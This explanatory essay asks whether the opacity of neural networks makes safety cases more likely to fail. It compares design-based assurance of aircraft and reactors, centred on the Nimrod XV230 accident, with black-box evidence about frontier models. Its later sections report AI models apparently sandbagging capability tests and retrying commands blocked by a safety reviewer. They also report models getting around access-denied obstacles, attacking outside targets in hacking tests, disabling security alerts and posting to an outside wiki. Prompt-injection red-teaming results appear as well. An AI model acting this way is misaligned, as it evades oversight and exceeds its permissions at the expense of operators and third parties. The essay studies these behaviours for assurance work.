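# Does the opacity of neural networks make safety cases more likely to fail?

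## What is a safety case, and how have safety cases failed?

A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting without unacceptable risk. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for reactors, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually before a decision to build or operate them. The practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety policies for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

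Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, a trained neural network has inner workings that nobody designed part by part. Its assessors (the people who judge the safety case, inside or outside the organisation that wrote it) therefore rely mostly on records of how it behaved. Whether this makes a safety case more likely to fail depends on how safety cases fail, and the loss of one British aircraft has become a standard example of such a failure.

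### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. Eighteen months earlier the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet and concluded that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

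Haddon-Cave thought the fire most likely began when fuel overflowed through a blow-off valve on one of the forward tanks during refuelling. In his account, the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, got in again through joints and seals, and gathered in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. The cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air through the bay, then set it alight. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no system for putting it out. The hazard had built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace connected a supplementary air-conditioning system in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

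According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft broke. In that case, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. An earlier Board of Inquiry had thought a leaking fuel coupling equally probable, and Haddon-Cave kept a leak as his second candidate. The Authority was itself created as a result of the Review, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement arm.

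The safety case should have caught this. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

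A hazard is a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm in its environment. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The most important one here, H73, was fire from the cross-feed duct, which BAE Systems left both open and unclassified. The ministry's team afterwards rated it "Tolerable". Representatives of QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

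### Claims, arguments and evidence

The basic unit of a sound safety case is a claim supported by an argument and evidence. In the Military Aviation Authority's example, the claim is that an aircrew are competent to do a defined task. The argument is that they have trained and qualified for the task, have flown it recently enough to stay in practice, and pass periodic assessments. The evidence is their course reports, logbooks and assessment records. Each part of the argument becomes a smaller claim with its own argument and evidence, until the whole case forms a tree. The claim at the top is that the system is safe to operate and its operators run it safely.

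Authors neglect the argument more often than any other part of a safety case. A logbook shows that a pilot flew on certain days, but only an argument can explain why flying on those days means the pilot is in practice. A critic can attack that argument, perhaps by objecting that the minimum number of hours is too low, without disputing any entry in the logbook.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case slightly differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch of a case for an AI model, the objective is that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, defined for illustration as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside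 testers who attacked the model, and expert opinion on which capabilities would be dangerous. The scope covers who can use the model, with which safeguards, and how much the model can improve before it needs a new case. The paper does not present the sketch as a sound safety case for any real model.

In theory, whoever writes the case also carries the burden of proof, and the system counts as unsafe until they show otherwise. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson have long worried that safety cases give false assurance. Despite his own criticisms, Haddon-Cave recommended keeping them in a slimmer form and still called them "invaluable" in 2017.

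### Three failures

Many things went wrong with the Nimrod case, some of which had little to do with reasoning. The ministry was cutting costs and reorganising, its project team delegated the task to a relatively junior person, and BAE Systems deliberately hid from its customer how much work remained. But three of the failures concern how people reason about safety, and these are the ones that a change in the available evidence might plausibly make better or worse.

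**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek, favour and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. For the Nimrod, the belief was that the aircraft was "safe anyway". People who believe this will treat the safety case as a record of what they already know, and see an unfinished hazard entry as unfinished paperwork. Thirty years of flying was real evidence of safety, but it did not show that the hazards still open on the list were unimportant, particularly as the aircraft had changed during those years and was ageing.

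Haddon-Cave thought the problem extended beyond the Nimrod. Among a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases in general, he listed "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which engineers argue that a platform is safe when they should be asking why it might not be. He saw the same danger in the diagrams that engineers use to lay out a safety argument, because the goal at the top is already the desired conclusion. One of his remedies was to rename safety cases "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it.

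It is hard to say how much confirmation bias contributed to the Nimrod safety case's failure. Someone who signs off a report without opening it hasn't weighed the evidence at all, so bias can't have affected how he weighed it. Still, the Review puts the assumption of safety at the root of the whole process, and it is easier to leave a report unread if you are already sure of its conclusion.

**Unexamined assumptions** are premises that the argument needs and that nobody has checked. They differ from confirmation bias in that a perfectly open-minded assessor can be caught by one. The Nimrod case contained several, and the Military Aviation Authority sets them against the facts:

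| Premise in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the affected zone. | The zone had neither. |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start. | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside. | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others. |
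| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours. | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 about one a fortnight on operational aircraft. |

These premises did more damage together than any would have done alone, because each made the others look less urgent. A missing fire extinguisher hardly seems to matter if the duct is insulated, is hot only for a few minutes on the ground, and runs next to fuel pipes that almost never leak. And if there is an extinguisher, there seems to be little reason to look closely at the duct. The Authority makes a similar point, that claiming protection from a fire system that did not exist could discourage any further thought about the fire. Crews would have spotted the error about the duct at once, but none of the operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, took part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

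**Unrecognised hazards** are hazards missing from the analysis. The Nimrod case only partly fits this category, because people had recognised that the duct could start a fire and listed the hazard as H73, but then failed to assess it properly. They never identified the path by which fuel could reach the duct, which ran out of the blow-off valve, back along the skin of the aircraft and into the dry bay. Earlier flights had already shown that the valve could expel fuel during refuelling and that fuel running along the fuselage would get back inside.

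A safety case can omit a hazard and still be correct in every other respect. Tim Kelly, a specialist in safety arguments at the University of York, warned against resting a case on the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated". That claim can be true of an unsafe system, because it covers only the hazards that somebody identified. Verification can miss a hazard in the same way, because it checks only whether the system as built meets its stated requirements. Checking whether those requirements cover all the hazards is a separate step, called requirements validation. If the valve and the duct on XV230 both worked as designed, testing each part against its own requirements would have found no fault.

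We can't infer from one accident how often safety cases fail in these ways, especially since the Nimrod is famous because its case failed so badly. Other evidence suggests the problems are more widespread, though it doesn't provide a failure rate. Haddon-Cave found similar complaints in Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its own guide.

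### How training produces an opaque system

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, for example, turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears 0. The program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next piece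 of text. The illustrative model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a trillion weights and is trained on web text using 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, then trained further using human feedback.

Developers specify much of this process, including the arrangement of the layers, the training text and the measure of error, but they do not specify the weights. No document records what any particular weight is for, so an inspector has nothing to compare it with. The cross-feed duct, by contrast, was put in a known place for a known purpose. A system is opaque when nobody can explain or predict its behaviour from its internal structure with present methods. Opacity is different from secrecy, because a developer can read every weight and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not know why the model answers one request and refuses another much like it. Opacity also comes in degrees. People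 may fully understand a network with a dozen weights, and researchers in interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, can account for some of what larger networks do.

### The claim under test

The claim is that opacity makes safety cases more likely to fail because it removes a check that used to limit confirmation bias, unexamined assumptions and unrecognised hazards. That check is design knowledge, meaning the knowledge, gained from how people specified and built a system, of what each part is for, how it works and how it can fail. Without it, an assessor must rely on behavioural evidence, which records what the system did in tests or in use but doesn't explain the mechanism behind it.

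The Nimrod illustrates how the check is supposed to work. Someone convinced that the aircraft is safe can take comfort in its thirty years of flying, but will find it harder to explain away a drawing that shows a very hot pipe in a bay where fuel can collect. An engineer can disprove the premise that the duct was in use only at engine start by tracing what the duct supplies. An analyst can also go through the aircraft zone by zone, asking what lies next to what and where a spilled liquid would run, without waiting for a fire. It is not obvious how to do the same for a neural network with a trillion weights.

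All three failures happened with the Nimrod, even though the aircraft was not opaque in this sense and its original manufacturer wrote most of the safety case. So opacity is not necessary for these failures. The claim has to be that, with the same people under the same pressures, they should occur more often or last longer when nobody can consult a design.

Feakins and colleagues come close to this claim but explain the facts differently. They argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and not merely because it did not crash in testing. They criticize much of the work on safety cases for frontier models for relying on reasoning closer to the second kind: the developer looked for problems before release and found none. They attribute this mainly to method, because researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting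 the practice of building the case from the start of development.

That is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, developers could fix the problem by changing their habits, and opacity would have little to do with it. Developers can and should record every decision about training data and methods, but those records would not show how the network works. An aircraft engineer who chooses a thicker pipe can usually say what the thickness does, whereas a developer who changes the training data generally has to train the model and test it to find out what the change did. The developer is then relying on behavioural evidence again.

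Opacity might amplify an old kind of failure or add a new one. It might amplify an old one when a team that already believes in its model treats clean test results as confirmation of safety, as the Nimrod team treated thirty years of flying. The most likely new failure involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. This has no real counterpart in older machines, since a part like the Nimrod's cross-feed duct does not behave differently because someone is inspecting it. Opacity is only part of this problem, because the model must also be capable enough to tell a test from real use, but opacity makes it harder to find out whether the model has done so.

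A single well-documented case is enough to show that a new kind of failure exists. To show that opacity amplifies an old kind, we would ideally compare failure rates between opaque and well-understood systems in similar organisations with similar stakes. Nobody appears to have such figures, so we have to rely on indirect evidence about how design knowledge works as a check, what assessors of neural networks have in its place, and whether the checks they still have can do the same job.

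## What does knowing the design let an assessor conclude?

Engineers who build a safety-critical system produce a series of documents, and an assessor can check each of them against the others. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the process in eight simplified steps. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, say they were among the first to propose structured safety cases. They illustrate several of the steps with an aircraft's autopilot, and the example extends easily to the rest.

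### From the environment to the safety case

The process begins with a description of the autopilot's environment. This covers the aircraft and its aerodynamics, the weather, the people the autopilot works with, and the sensors, including how and how often each one fails. The system requirements then describe the effects the autopilot should have on that environment, but not how it will produce them. In altitude-hold mode, for example, it must keep the aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude. An assessor learns from these two steps which conditions the designers expect the autopilot to work in, and what they mean by working. If the description leaves out a kind of icing, the safety case does not cover it.

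The third step is hazard analysis, in which engineers examine the environment and the requirements together to find circumstances that could lead to harm. One such hazard is an uncommanded pitch down, in which the aircraft's nose drops without anyone intending it. This hazard follows from the requirement to hold altitude, because an autopilot that does so must be able to lower the nose. The analysis produces a list of hazards that the assessor can check for omissions.

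The engineers then write safety requirements, which limit what the autopilot may do and how often it may fail. Aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) calculates what this requires. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If every aircraft has ten systems, each with ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of those hundred failures must occur less than about once in a billion hours. No manufacturer can test an autopilot for that long before selling it. But the regulations also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, and an assessor can check a design against that rule without waiting for a failure.

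In the fifth step, requirements validation, the engineers often return to the hazard analysis because safety measures introduce hazards of their own. For example, if they add a monitor that disconnects the autopilot when the nose drops too far, the crew may have to take over without warning, and this new hazard needs a requirement too. The assessor receives a table that pairs hazards with requirements and can easily see any hazard that has none.

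The engineers don't set down how the autopilot will work until the sixth step, the system specification. There they define which sensors it reads, what formula turns an altitude error into a movement of the elevator, and what happens when two sensors disagree. While writing the specification, they may find other circumstances that could be hazardous, and they send these back for another round of validation. So the list of hazards depends partly on someone having worked through the mechanism.

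Verification comes next and covers both the specification and the finished autopilot. The assessor gets reviews, analyses and test results, each tied to something the autopilot is supposed to do. The safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to call an "assurance case", comes last and argues that the work actually done is enough. They want it to be "an instrument for wider challenge" as well as a basis for the decision to let the aircraft fly.

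Bloomfield and Rushby locate the trouble with machine learning at the specification and verification steps, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in a particular instance. They describe a separate problem with general-purpose models. The first five steps need a known use in a known setting, and the developer of such a model doesn't know what other companies will build with it. That problem would remain even if somebody could explain every weight. A small network that only recognises runway markings can be opaque even though its use is clear. Opacity directly causes only the first problem, by depriving engineers of a specification and everything they would check against it. As an indirect result, they also miss hazards they would have noticed while writing one.

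### Tracing a requirement into the code

Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* describes a chain that runs from the overall safety goal to requirements for the aircraft, for each of its functions and for each system, and then through the software requirements to the code. Safety analysis stops at the system requirements. Below that point, developers only have to show correctness, meaning that the software meets the requirements above it. If a requirement for altitude hold is mistaken, correct software will therefore implement the mistake.

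Traceability is the record of these links. Most developers of airliner software follow guidelines called DO-178C, published in 2012 as a revision of DO-178B. According to Chen, developers check that every requirement has test cases for normal and abnormal conditions, and that every test case traces back to a requirement. An assessor can start from a requirement and see whether anybody implemented and tested it, or start from a piece of code and ask which requirement it implements. The amount of work depends on how serious a failure would be. Rushby counts 66 objectives in DO-178B for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 28 for Level D, where the consequences are minor.

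Tests that cover every requirement may still leave parts of the program untested, so developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Level A software has to meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen define in full in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The tests must enter and leave the program at every possible point, and must make every decision, and every condition within a decision, come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed.

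Suppose altitude hold should engage only if the pilot has selected it, the altitude sensors agree, and nobody is pushing on the control column. These three conditions have eight combinations, but the criterion requires only four tests. In one test, all three conditions are true and altitude hold should engage. In each of the other three, exactly one condition is false and altitude hold should not engage. For *n* conditions joined by "and", the criterion requires *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination would require 2<sup>*n*</sup>. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

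The saving depends on knowing that the code joins the conditions with "and". A sealed box with ten switches could contain any rule, so 11 tests would leave the results for the other 1,013 combinations unknown. An assessor who has read the code can therefore conclude more from the same 11 results than one who hasn't.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen also work through a case in which a diagram of the code exposes a missing test. The program should give "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and the code computes "A or B, and not both". It passes three reasonable tests, which try both inputs true, only A true, and only B true. Marking these tests on the diagram shows that none of them makes "A or B" false, because none sets both inputs to false. If a programmer had forgotten the first half and written only "not both", the faulty program would have passed the same three tests but wrongly given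 "true" when both inputs were false. A tester could try all four combinations of two inputs, but a flight-control program has too many combinations to try, so a diagram that shows which one is missing is useful.

Coverage can also reveal things that should not be there. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes three tasks: intent (the requirements ask for what people need), correctness (the system meets them) and innocuity (anything else in the system does no harm). Ordinary testing is poor at checking innocuity because testers usually look for the required functions. Aircraft developers address this by deriving their tests from the requirements and measuring how much of the code those tests run. If every requirement has passed its tests and some code has still never run, either the requirements lack detail or the code has no reason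 to exist. Rushby notes that such "dead" code is sometimes reachable and can then do something nobody intended.

In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen report, 74% of respondents called the cost of the criterion substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many developers also claim that it finds few errors, but Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a case study by Dupuy and Leveson in which the extra tests found important errors in parts of the software that black-box functional testing had not covered. This is only one case study, but it makes the relevant comparison, between testing with and without knowledge of the software's structure. Even full coverage doesn't prove the code correct, because a test can run a line containing the wrong constant and still produce the expected output.

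### Parts lists, diagrams and two relief valves

Failure modes analysis starts from a list of parts. For each part, the analyst asks how it could fail, what the immediate effect would be, how that would affect the whole system, and how anyone would find out. An altitude sensor might give no reading, in which case the autopilot can detect the failure and disconnect. It might also freeze at its last value, which is worse because the autopilot then registers no error and does nothing while the aircraft descends. The analyst needs the list to know which parts to ask about, and a diagram to see what each one affects.

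The method's tedium is useful because an analyst who works down a list has to consider even the parts that nobody worries about. If he skips one because he is sure it is harmless, he leaves a blank row that others can see.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one bad event and lists what could cause it, then lists what could cause each of those, until he reaches failures whose frequency he can estimate. He joins causes with "or" if any one of them would be enough, and with "and" if all of them would have to occur together.

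Take a pressure vessel with two relief valves, either of which can release enough gas to protect it. The bad event is that the pressure rises too far and neither valve opens. Each valve fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when it ought to open. The tree has two branches joined by "and", and if the failures are independent the analyst can multiply:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

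The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one valve makes the failure of the other no more likely. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each valve's failures come from a cause that disables both at once. The tree now needs an "or" at the top: either the shared cause strikes, or the two valves fail separately. With *p* for the failure probability of one valve and *b* for the shared fraction, the probability that both fail is approximately

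*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)<sup>2</sup> = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

This is about 5 in 100,000, or fifty times the original figure. The shared cause now accounts for about 98% of the risk. A third valve of the same kind, exposed to the same cause, would hardly help, because it would reduce only the second term, which is already tiny.

Test records would be slow to reveal the mistake. In 2,000 demands on the pair, each valve would fail about twice, as expected, and there would be a roughly 90% chance that the two never failed together. An assessor who had only those records could go on believing the one-in-a-million figure.

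The diagram gives the assessor a reason to doubt it. For example, both valves may sit on a single inlet pipe, which debris could block. The parts list may show that they are the same model from the same supplier, and so may have the same weak spring. Neither document will show that one technician adjusts both valves on the same afternoon with the same faulty gauge, so the assessor also needs to see the maintenance schedule or talk to the technician. Engineers have to estimate the 5 per cent figure from experience with similar equipment, not from the diagram, and if they have little experience they may get it badly wrong.

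Bloomfield and Rushby give the same warning about software. They think running two independently developed programs side by side almost certainly improves reliability, but that the improvement is very hard to quantify, and "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent". An assessor who knows the design is thus better able to show that a number is unsound than to supply the right one.

### What the design adds to the evidence

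Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that testing is not enough, because one needs to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the critical properties it should have. This is as much a slogan as an argument, but it becomes more convincing once we distinguish the things an assessor can do with a design that they can't do, or can't do as well, with a record of behaviour.

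An assessor who knows the design can rule out whole classes of behaviour. For example, some people fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that, by design, the core doesn't hold enough fissile material. They consider this much stronger than a calculation showing that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to form a critical arrangement. The calculation has to cover every way a core could melt, whereas the design argument doesn't depend on how it melts.

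In older aircraft, the autopilot had its own computers. Rushby points out that a faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but could not stop that system from calculating. Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so the separation now depends on the operating system and the network, which engineers must also show to be sound. A design argument may therefore no longer hold when the design changes, but the assessor knows which premise must be true and can check it.

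An assessor can get some of this benefit without understanding every component. A simple monitor that disconnects the autopilot when the nose drops too far will limit the damage even if the autopilot contains a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that engineers treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and surround them with such checks. This seriously qualifies the claim that opacity undermines safety cases, because an opaque part needn't make the whole system opaque. The approach works best where unsafe output is easy to describe, such as too steep a pitch angle. For a language model that does research or writes letters, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard even to specify, and that checking, if it is possible at all, is likely to involve more AI.

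Knowing the design also lets an assessor draw conclusions about untested conditions. Suppose the altitude hold works at 10,000 and 30,000 feet. An engineer who knows how thinner air affects the altitude hold, and that the same formula controls the elevator at every height in between, has good reason to expect it to work at 20,000 feet. Someone who has only the two test results can argue that 20,000 feet resembles the tested heights, but this is a weaker reason because he can't know whether the program treats that height as a special case.

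Rushby gives a more formal account of how knowledge of the design and testing combine. He calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the risk, so

P(failure on a demand) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure on a demand, if imperfect)

Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor at 1. They typically ask for enough random testing to show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted, based on how engineers built and analysed the software, that the chance of imperfection was below 1 in 10, they could reach the same overall figure by showing that it fails less than once in 100 demands, which would take roughly a tenth as many tests.

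The weak point is the 1 in 10, which is a judgement about the quality of somebody's reasoning. A developer who is fond of his software will be tempted to make it small. Rushby is wary of flattering values. He thinks the process for Level A aircraft software may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000, though a naive reading of the safety record would put it at about one in a billion. Even so, the formula explains why a modest number of tests can reasonably satisfy an assessor who has studied the design but not one who has only the same test results.

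Knowing the design also helps an assessor choose what to test. A specification shows where the autopilot switches from climbing to holding altitude, or from one sensor to another, and engineers know from experience that faults tend to cluster at such boundaries. Likewise, the structure of the program with two inputs, and of the valves on one inlet pipe, points to a particular test that somebody should run. A tester who doesn't know the structure must guess or sample at random, and random sampling often misses failures that lie in a narrow region. But people who test only where the drawings suggest trouble will miss whatever the drawings leave out, so a sensible programme includes some random tests.

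Finally, a design lets an outsider refute a safety claim by finding a flaw in the designer's argument, without having to produce a failure. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes a five-step method by which a certification authority can check a developer's coverage claim by hand. The analyst draws the code as a diagram, marks the tests on it, strikes out any test whose effect is hidden by another part of the logic, compares the remaining tests with the minimum the criterion requires, and confirms that the outputs are right. The result doesn't depend on the developer's confidence or on the analyst's opinion of the developer. This is the best reason to think that design knowledge restrains confirmation bias, since the check works even when the designer is unwilling to reconsider.

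Checking a design works only if somebody independent does it. According to Rushby, the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, leaves much of the oversight to engineers whom it approves but the manufacturers employ. He reports the argument in favour, that these engineers can know a system more intimately than any external reviewer. But they are also checking their own employer's work. An outsider can use a diagram to find a mistake, but only if somebody provides the diagram and pays for the time it takes to read it.

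## What evidence is there about a trained neural network?

An assessor of an autopilot can ask for its specification, its code and the table that pairs hazards with requirements, but an assessor of a frontier model gets mostly test results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that OpenAI published with its new flagship model in September 2026, contains examples of nearly every kind of test result.

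In December 2026 OpenAI also explained how it measures alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. It uses fixed tests for known problems, observations of models in training and real work, and AI agents that search for new kinds of misbehaviour. The company concedes that it relies on proxies because it can't put a model in every situation the model might meet. It also says that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a research question.

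### Capability evaluations and red teaming

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a task, such as breaking into a computer network. Success is strong evidence that it can. Failure is harder to interpret, because the test may have differed from the real task, the testers may have supplied poor tools, or the model may not have tried.

The blogger Zvi reviewed the biology results for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did slightly worse than the old one on some of OpenAI's own tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. Zvi guesses that the model detected the tests and held back. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

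Capability evaluations also support less of the safety argument than they used to. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, so arguments based on capability tests were enough. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues is an argument of this type. Nobody can make this argument about Astra's cybersecurity risks, because OpenAI itself judges that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A safety case for Astra has to rest on its safeguards and on how the model tends to behave.

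In red teaming, people or other AI models attack a model to make it misbehave. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for this, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own automated attacks of this type failed 99.79% of the time. That sounds close to perfect, but if every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is

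1 − 0.9979<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Gray Swan and OpenAI used different attacks, so we can't compare their figures directly. But a reader who sees only the rate per attempt will underestimate a patient attacker.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed attack proves depends on the attackers' skill and effort. AISI therefore wants a separate argument that the red team was capable and had good reason to try hard. The red team also needs enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra and got four, although under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Opacity did not cause this shortage of time, which OpenAI could fix by extending the deadline.

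### Tests of what a model tends to do

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend. Developers often test for this by putting the model in situations where misbehaving would help it finish a task, and counting how often it misbehaves.

Auto-review is a safeguard in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. OpenAI tested what models do just after Auto-review has refused a command. OpenAI counted a run as a failure if the model retried much the same command or exploited a badly configured safeguard, but not if the model stopped or looked for a safer way. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test, the obstacle came from the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

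An assessor can reasonably conclude that Astra respects such limits more often than Sol does. But someone who had seen only Astra's perfect score on the Auto-review test would have badly mispredicted its result on the other test, even though both tests measure what a model does after something blocks it.

Small changes to a test can also greatly change a model's behavior. OpenAI's card includes results from AISI, which gave Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Nobody has a theory of the model that would have predicted this thirtyfold drop.

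Fixed tests do seem useful for ranking models. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how someone will grade them, and found that those that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use. But the models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI had expected the opposite, if anything. A developer could therefore correctly conclude from tests that its new model behaves better than the old one, but misjudge how often either misbehaves.

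### Monitoring models in use

Monitoring can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. In a case OpenAI reported, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too. A tester would be unlikely to think of that case in advance. But monitoring finds a problem only after it has occurred.

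It also finds only what the monitors can recognise. OpenAI has AI models search old conversations for misbehaviour, starting with those in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. But a user who never discovers that the model deceived him has no reason to get annoyed. OpenAI lists other limits in its December account: rare failures may take a long time to appear, safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and the company's researchers don't use models the way its customers do.

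Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tried to combine the realism of monitoring actual use with the control of a test. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated the tools they called. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the genuine record out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so this one was good but not flawless. The misbehaviour figures count only flagged cases, so if the monitor missed half of the serious cases, the true rates would be about twice as high.

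Outsiders usually see production evidence only if the developer shares it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and had rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. This problem comes from secrecy rather than opacity, but it leaves an outside assessor with even less behavioural evidence than the developer has.

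### Records of data and training

OpenAI published much less about how it made Astra than about how Astra behaves. The card's section on data and training has one sentence about the data, which says that the datasets were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. A short paragraph adds that Astra was trained to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards better attempts. Elsewhere the card mentions training on examples of the Model Spec's principles. OpenAI's staff can presumably consult far more.

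Such records can change what a test result means. In its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI disclosed that its tests for hidden-instruction attacks came from the same data as the training examples. A high score therefore didn't show that the model could resist new attacks. For Astra, the company built the Auto-review test after training finished, so the model could not have been trained on it. An assessor who saw only the two scores would not know that Astra's deserves more weight.

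### Why black-box tests give low confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors who have no specification for a learned system, and no detailed understanding of how it works, can only use black-box methods such as random testing, red teaming and robustness checks. In their view, these methods "deliver very low confidence".

Their distinction between measured and useful claims helps explain why. "We ran the coverage tests and found no errors" is a measured claim about aircraft software. "The software has no unreachable code" is a useful claim, and the theory of coverage testing lets engineers infer it from the measured one. For Astra, a measured claim is that it never tried to get around Auto-review in OpenAI's test. The useful claim would be that it will respect safeguards in a customer's company. No accepted theory connects these two claims, and Astra's 19% failure rate in the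 similar test is a reason not to assume that the second follows from the first.

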